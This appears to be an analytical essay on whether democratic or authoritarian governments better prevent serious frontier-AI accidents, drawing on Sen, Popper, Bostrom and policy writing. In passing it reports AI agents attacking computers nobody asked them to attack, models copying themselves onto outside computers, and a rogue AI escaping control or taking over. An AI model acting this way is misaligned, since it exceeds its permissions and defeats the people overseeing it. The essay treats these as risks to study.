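# Whether democratic or authoritarian control of frontier AI better protects against serious accidents

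## What the question asks

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, including those that developers have not yet released. American companies make the strongest systems, and Chinese companies make their closest rivals. Many people who want the United States and its allies to stay ahead argue that an open society exposes and corrects its mistakes while an authoritarian state hides them, so a dangerous technology does less accidental damage in democratic hands. Critics who otherwise hold very different views dispute this on several grounds. The question here is only whether a developer's mistake is less likely to grow into a disaster under a democratic or an authoritarian government.

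### Accidents, misuse and repression

A serious AI accident is large harm that an AI system causes without any human intending it. For example, an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on computers by itself) that balances a power grid might misread a sensor and black out a region. The term also covers harm from a system that its developers no longer control, such as one that has copied itself onto outside computers and keeps working there. Such harm counts as an accident even if the system itself could be said to intend it.

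The question is about accidents, so it excludes misuse, such as a criminal using a model to shut down a hospital's computers, and repression, such as a government using AI to find and jail its critics. Fear of misuse and fear of repression are both common reasons for wanting democracies to lead, and they may well be stronger reasons than safety. But someone can be certain that the Chinese Communist Party would use advanced AI against its own citizens and still think Chinese laboratories no more accident-prone than American ones. It is also possible to worry that American companies are careless while trusting American intentions completely.

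The distinction between accidents and deliberate misuse is less clear when both depend on the same ability. A model that can break into a bank's computers for a thief can also do so by mistake, if it is badly supervised and misunderstands its task. Tests of hacking ability are therefore relevant to accidents as well as crime, though the people who run them usually have crime in mind.

### Who builds frontier AI, and under what kind of government

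Democratic control here means development under a government that voters can remove and that courts, a legislature and a free press keep in check. It does not mean that the public owns the laboratory or votes on what it builds. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes the frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also training models. All of these are private American firms, and citizens can elect the people who regulate them, sue them, and read what reporters find out about them. In practice, then, democratic control of frontier AI means that a handful of companies do business under US law.

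Authoritarian control means development under a government that voters cannot remove and that can suppress courts, press and opposition. At present that mostly means development by many Chinese companies under Communist Party rule, not by a single state laboratory carrying out a plan. Gul's list includes DeepSeek, which grew out of a side project at a hedge fund; Z.ai, which began at Tsinghua University; and Moonshot, Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and the food-delivery company Meituan. These firms compete with one another as fiercely as with American companies.

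The Party can still intervene in any of these companies. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes how it did so between 2020 and 2022. Regulators suspended the stock-market listing of the payments company Ant Group at the last minute, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices, and opened a cybersecurity investigation into the ride-hailing company Didi just after it listed in the United States. State entities took seats on some companies' boards. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, made companies register their algorithms with it.

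Yet regime type is a matter of degree, and experts in China can sometimes tell the government it is wrong and get a rule changed, at least on a technical matter and when the government wants growth. In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration drafted rules for generative AI that would have required developers to ensure "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" in all their training data and outputs, which was impossible. Chinese scholars held roundtables and published articles proposing softer wording, and Baidu and other companies quietly lobbied for much the same changes. The final rules, issued that July, reflected many of the scholars' suggestions. Singer and Sheehan describe a cycle in which the leadership tightens control when it feels technologically strong and loosens it when it feels behind, as it did after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

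Outside scrutiny of AI also varies within the United States, and a secret programme in a democracy may get less of it than a commercial chatbot in China. The press learns about a company's internal safety tests only if the company publishes them or an employee talks, and a government can classify a military project so that no reporter and very few legislators see it.

The United States and China also differ in much besides their systems of government, so a difference in safety between their AI industries need not be due to democracy or dictatorship. American laboratories mostly sell access to models that stay on their own computers. Chinese companies more often publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, so that anyone can download and run it. The publisher cannot take the model back after that, which matters for accidents. But the choice to publish weights seems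 to depend at least as much on business strategy as on the system of government. OpenAI has also released open-weight models, and Alibaba has kept some of its strongest models closed.

### How far ahead the United States is

A lead is how far one developer or country is ahead of the next, usually measured as the number of months the follower takes to match what the leader already had. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, measures it with an index that combines many tests into one score. OpenAI's o4-mini, released in April 2025, scored about 145 on this index. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking reached the same score in early November, so it trailed by a little under seven months. Among models released from 2023 to the end of 2025, Epoch AI found that China trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14, and that every model at the frontier was American.

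The newest figure is shorter. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (4 December 2026) reports that Moonshot's latest model took 93 days to reach a level previously associated with a closed American model. The figure comes from the Progress Index, which launched in October and tracks capability gains between releases. Ninety-three days probably understates the national lead. The article does not name the American model, which may not have been the best at the time, and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 to 47 on a separate index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, about 11 to 12 points below the leading closed models. Most American companies are also behind the frontier. Amazon, for example, needed 177 days to match Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on the Progress Index.

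People who follow both industries give higher estimates. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, put the lead at about six months in October, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). Dan Wang put it at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026). Based on all these estimates, about six months is a fair single figure for the end of 2026, and anything from three to nine is defensible.

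Estimates of the gap between Chinese and American models vary partly because companies release models intermittently. The gap shrinks on the day of a Chinese release and then grows until the next one. A Chinese model may also be better than an American model from March but worse than one from June, so the analyst has to choose which date to count from. The newsletter writer scaling01 gives a low and a high figure for the current gap in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, along with a separate estimate from the long-run trend. The trend estimate is steadier, but it depends on the choice of statistical model and can hide a real change of pace.

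Some widely quoted figures measure the gap in scores rather than months, which makes the race look closer. Stanford's AI Index put the difference between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent, as Caixin Global (2026) reported in April. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, gives a figure of around 3 percent and calls it the lowest on record. A small gap in scores can still represent a long time. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by eight points on its index. That gap was only about a twentieth of the leaders' scores, but it amounted to four months.

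The gap also depends on the ability being measured. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026) was published in July 2026 by the British and American governments' AI testing institutes. One test measured how often each model could turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3, then Moonshot's new model, scored 32.2 percent overall, against an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. By contrast, Gul ranks ByteDance's Seedance among the most capable video generators. The hacking result is more relevant to accidents, and it is awkward for the United States, the leader, because in mid-2026 the models most able to do damage by breaking into computer systems were American.

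The same lead in months can also represent different gaps in capability. On Epoch AI's index, the best models rose by about 24 points in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5. They then rose another 24 in roughly 15 months, reaching the record score of 174 that Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported for Claude Fable 5.2 in *The Epoch Brief* in November. If a point means about the same at both ends of the scale, a six-month lead is now nearly twice as large a gap in capability as it was a few years ago.

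It is harder to say whether the lead will last. The United States has a large advantage in computing power. Bogaart and colleagues report that it has received 72 percent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022, while China has received about 10 percent. But Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips, and an expert quoted in September in Chan and Castillo's *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) called the gap "narrow and fragile".

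The lead matters for safety in two ways. First, a front-runner could use it for pacing (deliberately slowing gains in capability so that safety work can keep up) without falling into second place. Second, the lead is only a delay. If an American company is first to reach a dangerous level of capability, a Chinese company will probably reach it some months later, under its own government's rules, so American leadership alone would not prevent a Chinese accident.

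### Four steps from a mistake to its repair

Error correction has four steps. Someone notices the mistake, others hear of it, someone with the power to act decides to act, and someone removes the cause.

Suppose a bus driver feels her brake pedal sink further than it should. She tells the workshop and the other drivers at her depot, and two of them have felt the same thing. The depot manager, who alone can take buses off the road, withdraws six and puts up with a day of complaints. A mechanic then finds that one batch of brake hoses leaks at the joint, and he replaces every hose from that batch.

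The process can fail at any step, and the crash would look the same to the passengers. The brake pedal may feel normal, so nobody notices a problem. The driver may keep quiet because she expects to lose her job if she complains. The manager may hear of the problem but care more about the timetable. Or the mechanic may top up the brake fluid without fixing the hoses, so the buses feel fine for a week. Each failure needs its own remedy. A law against sacking drivers who complain won't make a stubborn manager act, and press coverage that shames the manager into acting won't help the mechanic find the leak.

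The city might forbid any bus to leave the depot without a yearly brake test. This is an example of prior control, which means forbidding, licensing or halting an activity before it has caused harm, whether or not anyone has noticed a fault. Or a bus might roll into a hedge and hurt nobody, and the scare might get all the hoses checked. This would be a warning shot, an accident small enough to survive that reveals a danger of larger ones.

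### Where the positions part

Four positions dominate the argument over AI:

- Democracies are safer, because people who are free to speak, publish, sue and vote bring mistakes to light and force someone to correct them.
- Authoritarian governments are safer, or could be, because they can forbid or stop dangerous work without waiting for a majority, a lawsuit or a disaster.
- The attempt to win is itself the main cause of accidents, because it leads to racing, in which developers cut safety work in order to reach a capability before a rival.
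- Victory would undo the democratic advantage, because it could bring a concentration of power, with the strongest AI in the hands of so few people that others can no longer check them.

A person can hold more than one of these views. They might think that openness prevents accidents and also that a race removes most of the benefit. Sullivan comes close to this position, since he wants the United States to stay ahead but warns against doing so at the expense of safety.

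The oldest disagreement is about whether openness reduces accidents at all, by helping people notice problems and report them. This question is not specific to AI, and there is evidence on it from reactors, aircraft and epidemics. Even if openness clearly helps in those fields, it might not work for AI. A soft brake pedal is easy to recognise, but a flaw in an AI system may be invisible to the people who built it, and a free press cannot report what nobody has noticed. The few people who do notice a flaw may work for a company that has commercial reasons to keep it private, whether the country is democratic or authoritarian.

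The dispute over who can order a halt concerns the third step. Someone must have the legal power to stop a laboratory and be willing to use it. Those who see an advantage in authoritarian control base most of their case on this step. Those who fear an AI race respond that a government determined to win will not use the power, whether it is democratic or authoritarian.

The last disagreement is about whether a mistake can be repaired in time. All four steps come after the mistake, so they protect people only if enough remains afterwards to repair. At the depot, the hedge stopped the first bus. If the brakes had first failed on a mountain road, only the yearly test could have saved the people on board, however frank the drivers and responsive the manager. Even people who agree about democracy differ sharply on how far frontier AI resembles the mountain road.

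## The case for democracies: mistakes come to light and are corrected

Condoleezza Rice, US secretary of state under George W. Bush and now director of the Hoover Institution at Stanford University, has argued for democratic control on these grounds since at least 2024. She assumes that AI will go wrong somewhere and would rather it happen in a country with congressional hearings and investigative reporters, because she expects the Chinese government to hide its AI failures as it hid the early spread of Covid.

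Condoleezza Rice made this argument on two podcasts in 2025. The chapter list for Big Technology Podcast's *Condoleezza Rice* (2025), released on 16 July, includes a segment titled "Why Democracies Matter If AI Goes Wrong". Rice and Altman's *The future of emerging technologies* (2025) came out on 7 November as part of a Stanford series hosted by the scientist Russ Altman. In Stanford Engineering's transcript of the episode, she says she would "rather have those mistakes take place in a democracy", and moments later gives this as one of her reasons for wanting only a light touch on regulation.

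Rice has since added the premise that nobody will ever be able to predict all the problems AI will create. According to Funds Society's *Condoleezza Rice warns that the AI race between the United States and China will define the world order* (2026), she told an audience of financial executives that this is why an open society should develop the technology. She would expect Americans to find and fix a mistake sooner even if both countries made the same one, so her argument does not require American engineers to be more careful than Chinese ones.

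### The argument step by step

Spelled out in full and matched to the four steps of error correction, the argument needs seven premises:

1. Whoever builds frontier AI will make some mistakes that nobody foresaw. (A claim about facts, before the four steps begin.)
2. A democracy has more people who are free to look for mistakes, such as reporters, academics and rival companies, so someone notices sooner. (Noticing; facts.)
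3. Someone who notices a mistake risks less and gains more by speaking up in a democracy than under an authoritarian government. (Telling others; incentives.)
4. Someone in the democracy has the legal power to make the developer stop or change course. (Deciding to act; facts.)
5. That person expects to lose votes, money or reputation by doing nothing. (Deciding to act; incentives.)
6. The developer knows how to remove the cause and still has time to do it. (Removing the cause; facts.)
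7. If democracies lead, more of the mistakes happen in democracies and fewer happen elsewhere. (Facts, about where the four steps take place.)

Anyone can check most of the factual premises against laws, newspapers and accident reports. The premises about incentives are harder to check because they concern what people expect to happen to them. Reporters may be free to print leaks, for example, in a country where nobody leaks. Some American incentives discourage candour. An engineer in San Francisco who talks to the press is very unlikely to be imprisoned but may lose a lot of money. Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, writes that Anthropic's stock-market flotation made hundreds of its employees worth more than $100 million each. People with that much money in shares have a reason to keep quiet about a flaw that would lower the share price.

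The premise about where mistakes happen is also fairly weak, since a lead of about six months only delays when Chinese companies can make mistakes with comparable systems. A better version of the premise is that the leader usually meets a new danger first. If American companies publish what went wrong and Chinese engineers take notice, the Chinese companies get about six months' warning, and American openness would help to prevent Chinese accidents too.

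### Popper and Sen

The idea is much older than AI. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper asked how to arrange institutions so that bad rulers can do only limited damage. He thought this should replace the question philosophers had asked since Plato, which was who should rule, because any answer to that question will sometimes put fools or criminals in power. He called a system democratic if people can get rid of their government without bloodshed.

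Popper thought about policy in the same way. Since nobody can foresee all the effects of a reform, a government should make changes small enough that it can compare the results with what it expected and then adjust. Even a well-meaning dictator finds this hard, because people are afraid to complain to him and so he does not learn whether his measures are working. Rice's argument is very close to this, and it shares the premise that nobody can predict the problems. But Popper recommended small steps as well as the freedom to complain. Rice's advice to "run hard and run fast" does not fit with small steps, and a company that releases a much stronger model to hundreds of millions of people is not obviously taking them.

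The economist Amartya Sen pointed out in *Development as Freedom* (1999), and in earlier essays, that no functioning democracy with a free press has ever had a major famine. He gave two reasons. First, reporters and opposition politicians bring news of hunger from remote districts to the capital, where officials might otherwise not hear of it or not believe it. Second, rulers do not go hungry in a famine, so under a dictatorship they may not suffer from it at all. If they face elections and a hostile press, a famine can end their careers, which gives them a strong reason to act early.

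Sen's main comparison was between China and India. In the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong tried to collectivise farming and industrialise rapidly, and close to 30 million people died in the famine of 1958–61. Local officials competed to report huge harvests, and at the worst point the government believed it had about 100 million tonnes more grain than it did. No newspaper could print the truth and no opposition party could campaign on it, and the policies went largely uncorrected for three years. India had a famine as late as 1943, when two to three million people died in Bengal under British rule. It has had none on that scale since independence in 1947, although its harvests have failed badly several times. During a drought in the early 1970s, for example, the state of Maharashtra hired millions of people on public works so that they could afford to eat.

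Critics of Sen's rule cite deaths from hunger in Bihar in 1966–67, Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005. Whether these are exceptions depends on how many deaths make a famine major and how well a democracy has to function. Sen himself pointed out a more important limit, which is that Indian democracy was good at preventing famine but poor at dealing with ordinary malnutrition. Children who are slightly underfed for years rarely make the news the way starving crowds do. Sen and the economist Jean Drèze calculated that India's normal death rate was so much higher than China's that it led to more extra deaths every eight years than China's whole famine.

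So Sen's evidence best supports Rice's argument for AI failures that resemble a famine. Any reporter who visits the district can see a famine, and it develops slowly enough for a government to respond. Sen stressed that it is also cheap to stop, because it usually affects a small part of the population and the state mainly has to replace their lost incomes. A flaw in an AI system might have none of these features. A model that gives millions of people slightly worse medical advice without anyone noticing would be more like malnutrition.

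### Why Drexel and Kelley expect the catastrophe in China

Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley, then at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, developed the argument for AI in much more detail than Rice. *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (2023), their article for Foreign Affairs, starts from Chernobyl, a disaster at a Soviet power station while the superpowers were worrying about nuclear war. They expect something similar with AI, this time in China. Unlike Rice, they think China will make more mistakes as well as handle them worse.

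They base much of their explanation on censorship. Disasters in the United States tend to stay in the news and lead to stricter safety rules. In China the state cuts the coverage short, and the public either forgets or never learns what happened, which Drexel and Kelley call "disaster amnesia". After two high-speed trains collided near Wenzhou in 2011, the public protested and the government promised reform, but the wreckage is now buried. Chinese businesses therefore have little reason to be careful, and citizens have unusual faith in new technology. In a 2022 Ipsos survey, nearly four in five Chinese respondents thought the benefits of AI outweighed the risks, compared with 35 percent of Americans.

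China's ambition to be the world's leading centre of AI by 2030 adds to the danger. Drexel and Kelley argue that a challenger usually takes more risks than the country it is trying to overtake. They compare the AI effort with earlier rushes, including the Great Leap Forward and the push into commercial satellite launches, during which a rocket hit a Chinese town in 1996. Officials also have good reason to hide failures. At least a million people in China contracted HIV in the 1990s by selling blood or receiving contaminated transfusions. Local officials suppressed the evidence for years to protect their careers, and many were promoted even after the facts were known.

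In Webster's *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, Kelley said that whistleblowers in China have essentially no protection and rarely manage to inform the public, so they would take a large personal risk for little effect. Kelley also thought that Americans had become wary of technology through hard lessons, and that the Chinese public would not do the same because its media do not report any such lessons.

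A year after the article, CNAS's *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), by Drexel and Caleb Withers, surveyed how AI could cause a catastrophe. It concluded that perhaps the most underappreciated feature of the risk was "the outsized likelihood of AI catastrophes originating from China", which it attributed to the Party's efforts to speed up AI development, its record of mismanaging crises, and its censorship of information about accidents. The report defines a catastrophe as an event that requires the highest level of state response and whose effects are at first unmanageable or mismanaged. On that definition, a government's competence partly determines whether an event is a catastrophe, so the same AI-induced blackout might be a catastrophe in one country but only a disaster in another.

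The strongest part of this case is its account of officials hiding bad news, which explains why they do it and gives examples from several decades. The rest is less convincing. Nearly all the accidents that Drexel and Kelley discuss are Chinese or Soviet, so these cases cannot show that democracies have fewer. One of their examples of recklessness is He Jiankui, who secretly edited the genes of human embryos and announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018. But the Chinese state imprisoned him for it, after foreign outrage, as they point out. And a survey of the general public is weak evidence of how careful the engineers are.

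Drexel and Kelley's description of the United States is also out of date. In 2023 they described Washington and Silicon Valley as many years into a backlash against moving fast and breaking things. Funds Society reported that by 2026 Rice, who wants the country to move fast, was worried that Americans were too sceptical about AI. Drexel and Kelley count that scepticism as a safeguard.

Drexel and Kelley anticipated two objections. The first is that China regulates AI more than the United States does. *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI* (Carr, 2026) describes an extensive Chinese system of rules, assessments, technical standards and government oversight. Drexel and Kelley answer that much of China's AI legislation exists to keep companies obedient and competitive and to suppress information that threatens the regime. The second objection is that China lags behind and so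 does not have the most dangerous systems. They answer that Chinese developers can copy or steal an advanced model and remove its safety features. The gap is also now only about six months, so lagging behind offers little protection.

If countries take more risks when they are behind, an American lead makes Chinese accidents more likely, which complicates the case for keeping the United States ahead. CNAS warns in *Catalyzing Crisis* that China's sense of being behind could raise the overall risk, even though the American lead may be a strategic advantage.

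### OpenAI and Amodei in 2026

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a June proposal for a federal framework, argues that democracies are "uniquely positioned" to develop powerful AI responsibly because they have public accountability, transparency, independent oversight and the ability to "course-correct through representative government". It adds that no single company should decide how fast AI advances. OpenAI has an interest in the conclusion, since it is an American company that wants to keep building AI.

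Most of the safeguards in the proposal serve the first two steps of error correction. Companies would test their models for severe risks and hire outside auditors every year. They would also publish safety reports and tell the authorities about critical incidents, and the law would protect employees who raise concerns. The proposal is much weaker on the third step. CAISI, the federal testing centre, would examine the most capable models before public release and recommend changes, but it could not block a release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead without penalty. OpenAI does want enforceable consequences for companies that break their safety obligations, and Congress could pass a stricter law. Until it did, developers would decide for themselves whether to release a model that had tested badly.

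Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also wants democracies to lead, but mostly because he worries about governments deliberately misusing AI rather than about accidents. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he cites military power and the danger that AI could make repression permanent. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* likewise singles out the Chinese Communist Party as the regime most able to use frontier AI to entrench authoritarianism.

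Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that not building the technology could simply leave it in the hands of authoritarian powers. For this to be a safety argument, projects with ties to the Party would have to run alignment risks that American companies are preventing. (Alignment means getting an AI system to do what its developers intend.) American companies would then have to be more careful, which is a stronger claim than Rice's. Amodei's own essay gives reasons to doubt it. It describes a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacking computers that nobody had asked them to attack, and it says that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. American companies failed to prevent these incidents, but the public did find out about them, which fits Rice's claim about exposure better than the claim that American companies are more careful.

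### From exposure to light regulation

The weakest inference in Rice's argument is the one about regulation. Hearings and investigative reporting bring a mistake to light, but they don't correct it. A senator can embarrass a chief executive and a newspaper can print the internal emails, and the company can still carry on as before. It will change only if a regulator issues an order, Congress passes a law, or the company fears a court or its customers enough to act. If regulation is light, the regulator can do little, so correction depends on Congress, the courts or customers.

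Sen's evidence does not support Rice's argument here. Famine relief in India came from the state, which had the officials, money and written procedures to provide it. The procedures went back to codes that British administrators drew up in the 1880s. The press and voters made sure that the state used these resources. Bengal had similar procedures in 1943, but the authorities never formally declared a famine, which would have obliged them to start relief.

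In late 2026, the United States seemed to be exposing the dangers of frontier AI without correcting them. Kornbluh lists warnings that were public by the end of November. METR, an independent evaluator, had found that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace. Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, had warned of "a meaningful risk" of an AI takeover within six to 12 months. Anthropic had told investors that it might release models whose behaviour it could not adequately verify. President Trump, however, had said that the United States opposes "anything to control" the technology. People had noticed the danger and warned the public, as Rice would hope, but the government had not acted.

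Others who want the United States to win do not share her conclusion. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told a House committee that winning the race was necessary but not sufficient, and that the country also had to get safety right (Clark 2025, *Testimony of Jack Clark*).

A good reply on Rice's behalf is that she objects to early regulation more than to regulation itself. In Fox News' *America must win AI race against 'great competitor' China, Condoleezza Rice warns* (2025), she accepts that "regulation will come" and asks only that it not stop innovation. In 2026 she proposed a framework to align the interests of AI developers, infrastructure companies and the federal government to avoid "an AI 9/11". At an Atlantic Council event shortly before the 2024 election, she argued for waiting because regulators will sometimes regulate what they do not understand. On this view, mistakes have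 to come to light first so that lawmakers learn what to forbid. Bad laws are also mistakes, and they can take years to repeal.

Amodei wants much stricter rules than Rice does, but he provides some of the best support for this reply. He cites the economist Friedrich Hayek's point that regulators often lack the information they need, and the Collingridge dilemma, in which people often cannot see what a technology will do until it is too late to manage it easily. Anthropic ran into the same problem with its voluntary safety policy. If a company fixes its list of requirements in advance, he writes, the unimportant ones could easily take up 95 percent of the effort while some of the biggest risks are left off the list. Laws are harder to rewrite than company policies, so Anthropic at first supported only laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures, tests and serious incidents.

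Exposure can also lead companies to correct mistakes without a regulator. The attack by OpenAI's agents helped convince Amodei that the industry should slow down, and Anthropic promised, though no law required it, to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. When companies do nothing, voters can still demand a law. Drexel and Kelley give the example of Ohio, where legislators were already making progress on new safety rules a few months after a train carrying toxic chemicals derailed at East Palestine in February 2023.

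These are good reasons to wait while lawmakers do not know what to regulate, but Amodei thinks that time is over. He now wants the government to have the power to block dangerous models, because the risks have become clear and Congress can take several years to act, during which AI can change beyond recognition.

Rice's point about ignorance also applies much less to a power to halt than to detailed rules. People who write detailed rules have to guess what will go wrong, while a body that can order a halt can wait until an engineer or a reporter has found the fault. Rice could therefore still dislike detailed rules and trust hearings and the press, yet want a public body to have the power to order a halt. Without that power, the American advantage depends on a company choosing to stop itself or on Congress passing a law in time.

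## The case for authoritarian control: the power to forbid and to halt

The case for authoritarian control rests mainly on the power to order a halt. It is strongest for accidents so large that even the first must be prevented, which requires control in advance. Investors lose money and engineers lose their jobs as soon as a halt is ordered, but the people it saves never find out, because the accident doesn't happen. In a democracy, the investors and engineers can sue, lobby and vote, and a politician who stopped a dangerous model in time would have little to show for it except their complaints, which an authoritarian ruler can ignore.

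Democracies do require advance approval for some products. No company may sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration has approved it. But Congress did not require companies to show that new drugs were safe until 1938, the year after a poisonous medicine killed about 100 people. A defender of authoritarian control would call this typical, since voters and legislators tend to accept a ban only after seeing the harm it would have prevented. An authoritarian government may also be quicker to use powers that democracies have too, as when China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX two days before the United States did.

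### Authoritarian environmentalism

Political scientists have examined this argument most closely for pollution and climate change. Cutting emissions also hurts particular industries and voters now, while the benefits come later and go mostly to other people. In 2010 the scientist James Lovelock said it might be necessary "to put democracy on hold for a while". That year, in *The Coming of Environmental Authoritarianism*, Mark Beeson wrote that he found authoritarian regimes unattractive but thought they might cope with Asia's environmental problems better than some of the region's democracies.

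Gilley (2012), in *Authoritarian Environmentalism and China's Response to Climate Change*, described a system that concentrates authority in a few agencies run by "capable and uncorrupt elites" and gives the public little part in making policy or carrying it out. Such officials can follow scientific advice even when businesses and voters dislike it. Beeson (2017), in *Coming to Terms with the Authoritarian Alternative*, reports that when air pollution in Beijing and other big cities became a political problem, the central government ordered some of the worst polluters to close or to move somewhere less politically sensitive. This shows how fast such a government can act, though relocating a factory moves its pollution elsewhere.

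Gilley assumes in his definition that the officials are able and honest, but whether they are is a large part of the question. Even he found that China's system was better at producing policies than results.

The political scientist Shiran Victoria Shen offers an explanation in *Can Autocracy Handle Climate Change?* (2024). A central government depends on local officials to enforce its rules, but they may have other interests. It can check on them with "police patrols" by sending its own inspectors, or it can wait for "fire alarms", which are complaints from residents, campaigners and other outsiders. Fire alarms take the government little effort, but more people dare to raise them in a democracy, so an autocracy needs more patrols. In the first wave of China's central environmental inspections, the authorities penalised 29,000 companies, detained 1,527 people and held more than 18,000 officials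 to account.

Shen thinks that repeated surprise inspections of this kind have worked against pollution. Gilman's *China's Environmental Authoritarianism* is also fairly favourable, describing a shift from poorly enforced rules to more effective central control. In China's carbon-trading scheme, however, some of the contractors that local governments hired to check companies' emissions figures knowingly helped to fabricate them. According to Review of Democracy's *China's Carbon Gambit* (2025), the scholars Nomi Claire Lazar and Jeremy Wallace warn against assuming that delay makes democracies dysfunctional or that efficiency makes authoritarian governments superior.

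Frontier AI would be easier to police than pollution in one respect. Only a few dozen companies train the strongest models, and they need large data centres, whereas China has factories in every county. An order from Beijing to stop a training run would probably take effect. Knowing when to give the order is harder, because nobody can measure whether a model is dangerous as reliably as an inspector can measure what comes out of a chimney.

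### What Bostrom's vulnerable world requires

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gives a more general reason to want strong powers of prevention. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed in their effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Balls cannot be put back once drawn, so people have to hope that the urn contains no black ones.

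His hypothesis is that it does contain at least one. If technological development continues, he proposes, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless it leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". The world is in this condition as long as three things are true:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
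- No institution can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake.
- People's motives vary widely, so that many act out of self-interest and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as any event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a drop in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade.

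Bostrom's main example is a world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Some people would do it, so states could protect their cities only by watching everybody. He imagines a "High-tech Panopticon", in which each person wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI analyses the recordings, and officers intervene if something looks suspicious. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person a year, which is less than one percent of world GDP. It would do little about dangerous behaviour by states themselves, so he adds global governance strong enough to compel them.

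Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He concludes that it gives people a *pro tanto* reason to support stronger policing and global governance, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh. He doesn't say whether they do, so his argument is not the plea for a world police state that readers sometimes take it for. He also warns that building a system for such policing and governance, even for emergencies, risks "turnkey totalitarianism", although he thinks the risk might be worth taking.

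He does not argue for dictatorship either. He is interested in the policing power to suppress acts that a very large majority of the population condemns, which an elected government could also have. He comes closest to the authoritarian argument when he discusses a country that refuses the necessary surveillance because it values privacy. If a single attack could kill billions, he writes, such a country would resemble a failed state that shelters terrorists. He also accepts that the hypothesis allows for one dominant superpower to impose the solution on everybody else.

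The paper gives less support to the authoritarian case on accidents, because the Panopticon is mainly a defence against people who want to cause destruction. Bostrom puts accidents in a separate category, in which a technology carries a hidden risk and the people in charge would go ahead even if they were all cooperating, because they wrongly believe that the benefits outweigh the harms. A power to halt would not prevent such an accident if nobody who held it saw a reason to use it.

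Bostrom gives the example of Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954. Scientists calculated that the bomb would explode with a force of about six megatons because they wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in it would not contribute. The force was 15 megatons, and fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The United States government could have cancelled the test at any moment, but it did not know that it should.

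The paper's argument about timing best supports authoritarian control. A system of surveillance and response would take years to build, but a new danger might leave only days or even hours to react. A government that had to create its powers after the danger appeared would be too late, while China's government already has many of them. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world vulnerable in the way Bostrom describes, and warns against relying too heavily on governance for protection.

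### The argument applied to China

Few people who write about AI safety say openly that Chinese control might be better, and much of the discussion takes place on internet forums. One post, *Is CCP authoritarianism good for building safe AI*, describes American regulation as "do it until we ban it", whereas a Chinese company knows that the government might close it or imprison its staff. The author doubts that Washington would intervene meaningfully in AI research if powerful AI arrives soon, and thinks the Communist Party would be less concerned with profit.

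A longer 2026 essay, *China won't win the AI race, but would it be much worse*, credits its main idea to Victor Shih, an expert on Chinese politics. The idea is that the Party would have every reason to stop a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, that had escaped its developers' control. The Party cares above all about staying in power, and such a system would threaten its rule much as an invading army would. The author adds that, perversely, the more someone thinks the Party is obsessed with power, the more they should trust it to halt a rogue AI.

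The author expects the American government to step in much later than China's. American officials are reluctant to interfere with private companies and may not feel they have voters' support until there is a public outcry. By then a model might already have escaped unnoticed. The Chinese state is closely involved in AI development from the start, and the author believes it plans to place officials inside companies to watch for systems that resist control.

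The essay also offers evidence that China is willing to slow down. The Chinese government refused Nvidia's H200 chips even after the United States had lifted its ban on selling them, and it publicised court rulings that protect workers from replacement by AI. Both examples are weak evidence about safety, because the government refused the chips to help its own chip industry and the rulings protect jobs. They suggest that Chinese leaders will sometimes put another goal ahead of faster AI, but not that preventing accidents is one of those goals. The author does not claim otherwise, still instinctively opposes a Chinese lead, and adds that nobody could stop a sufficiently capable rogue AI.

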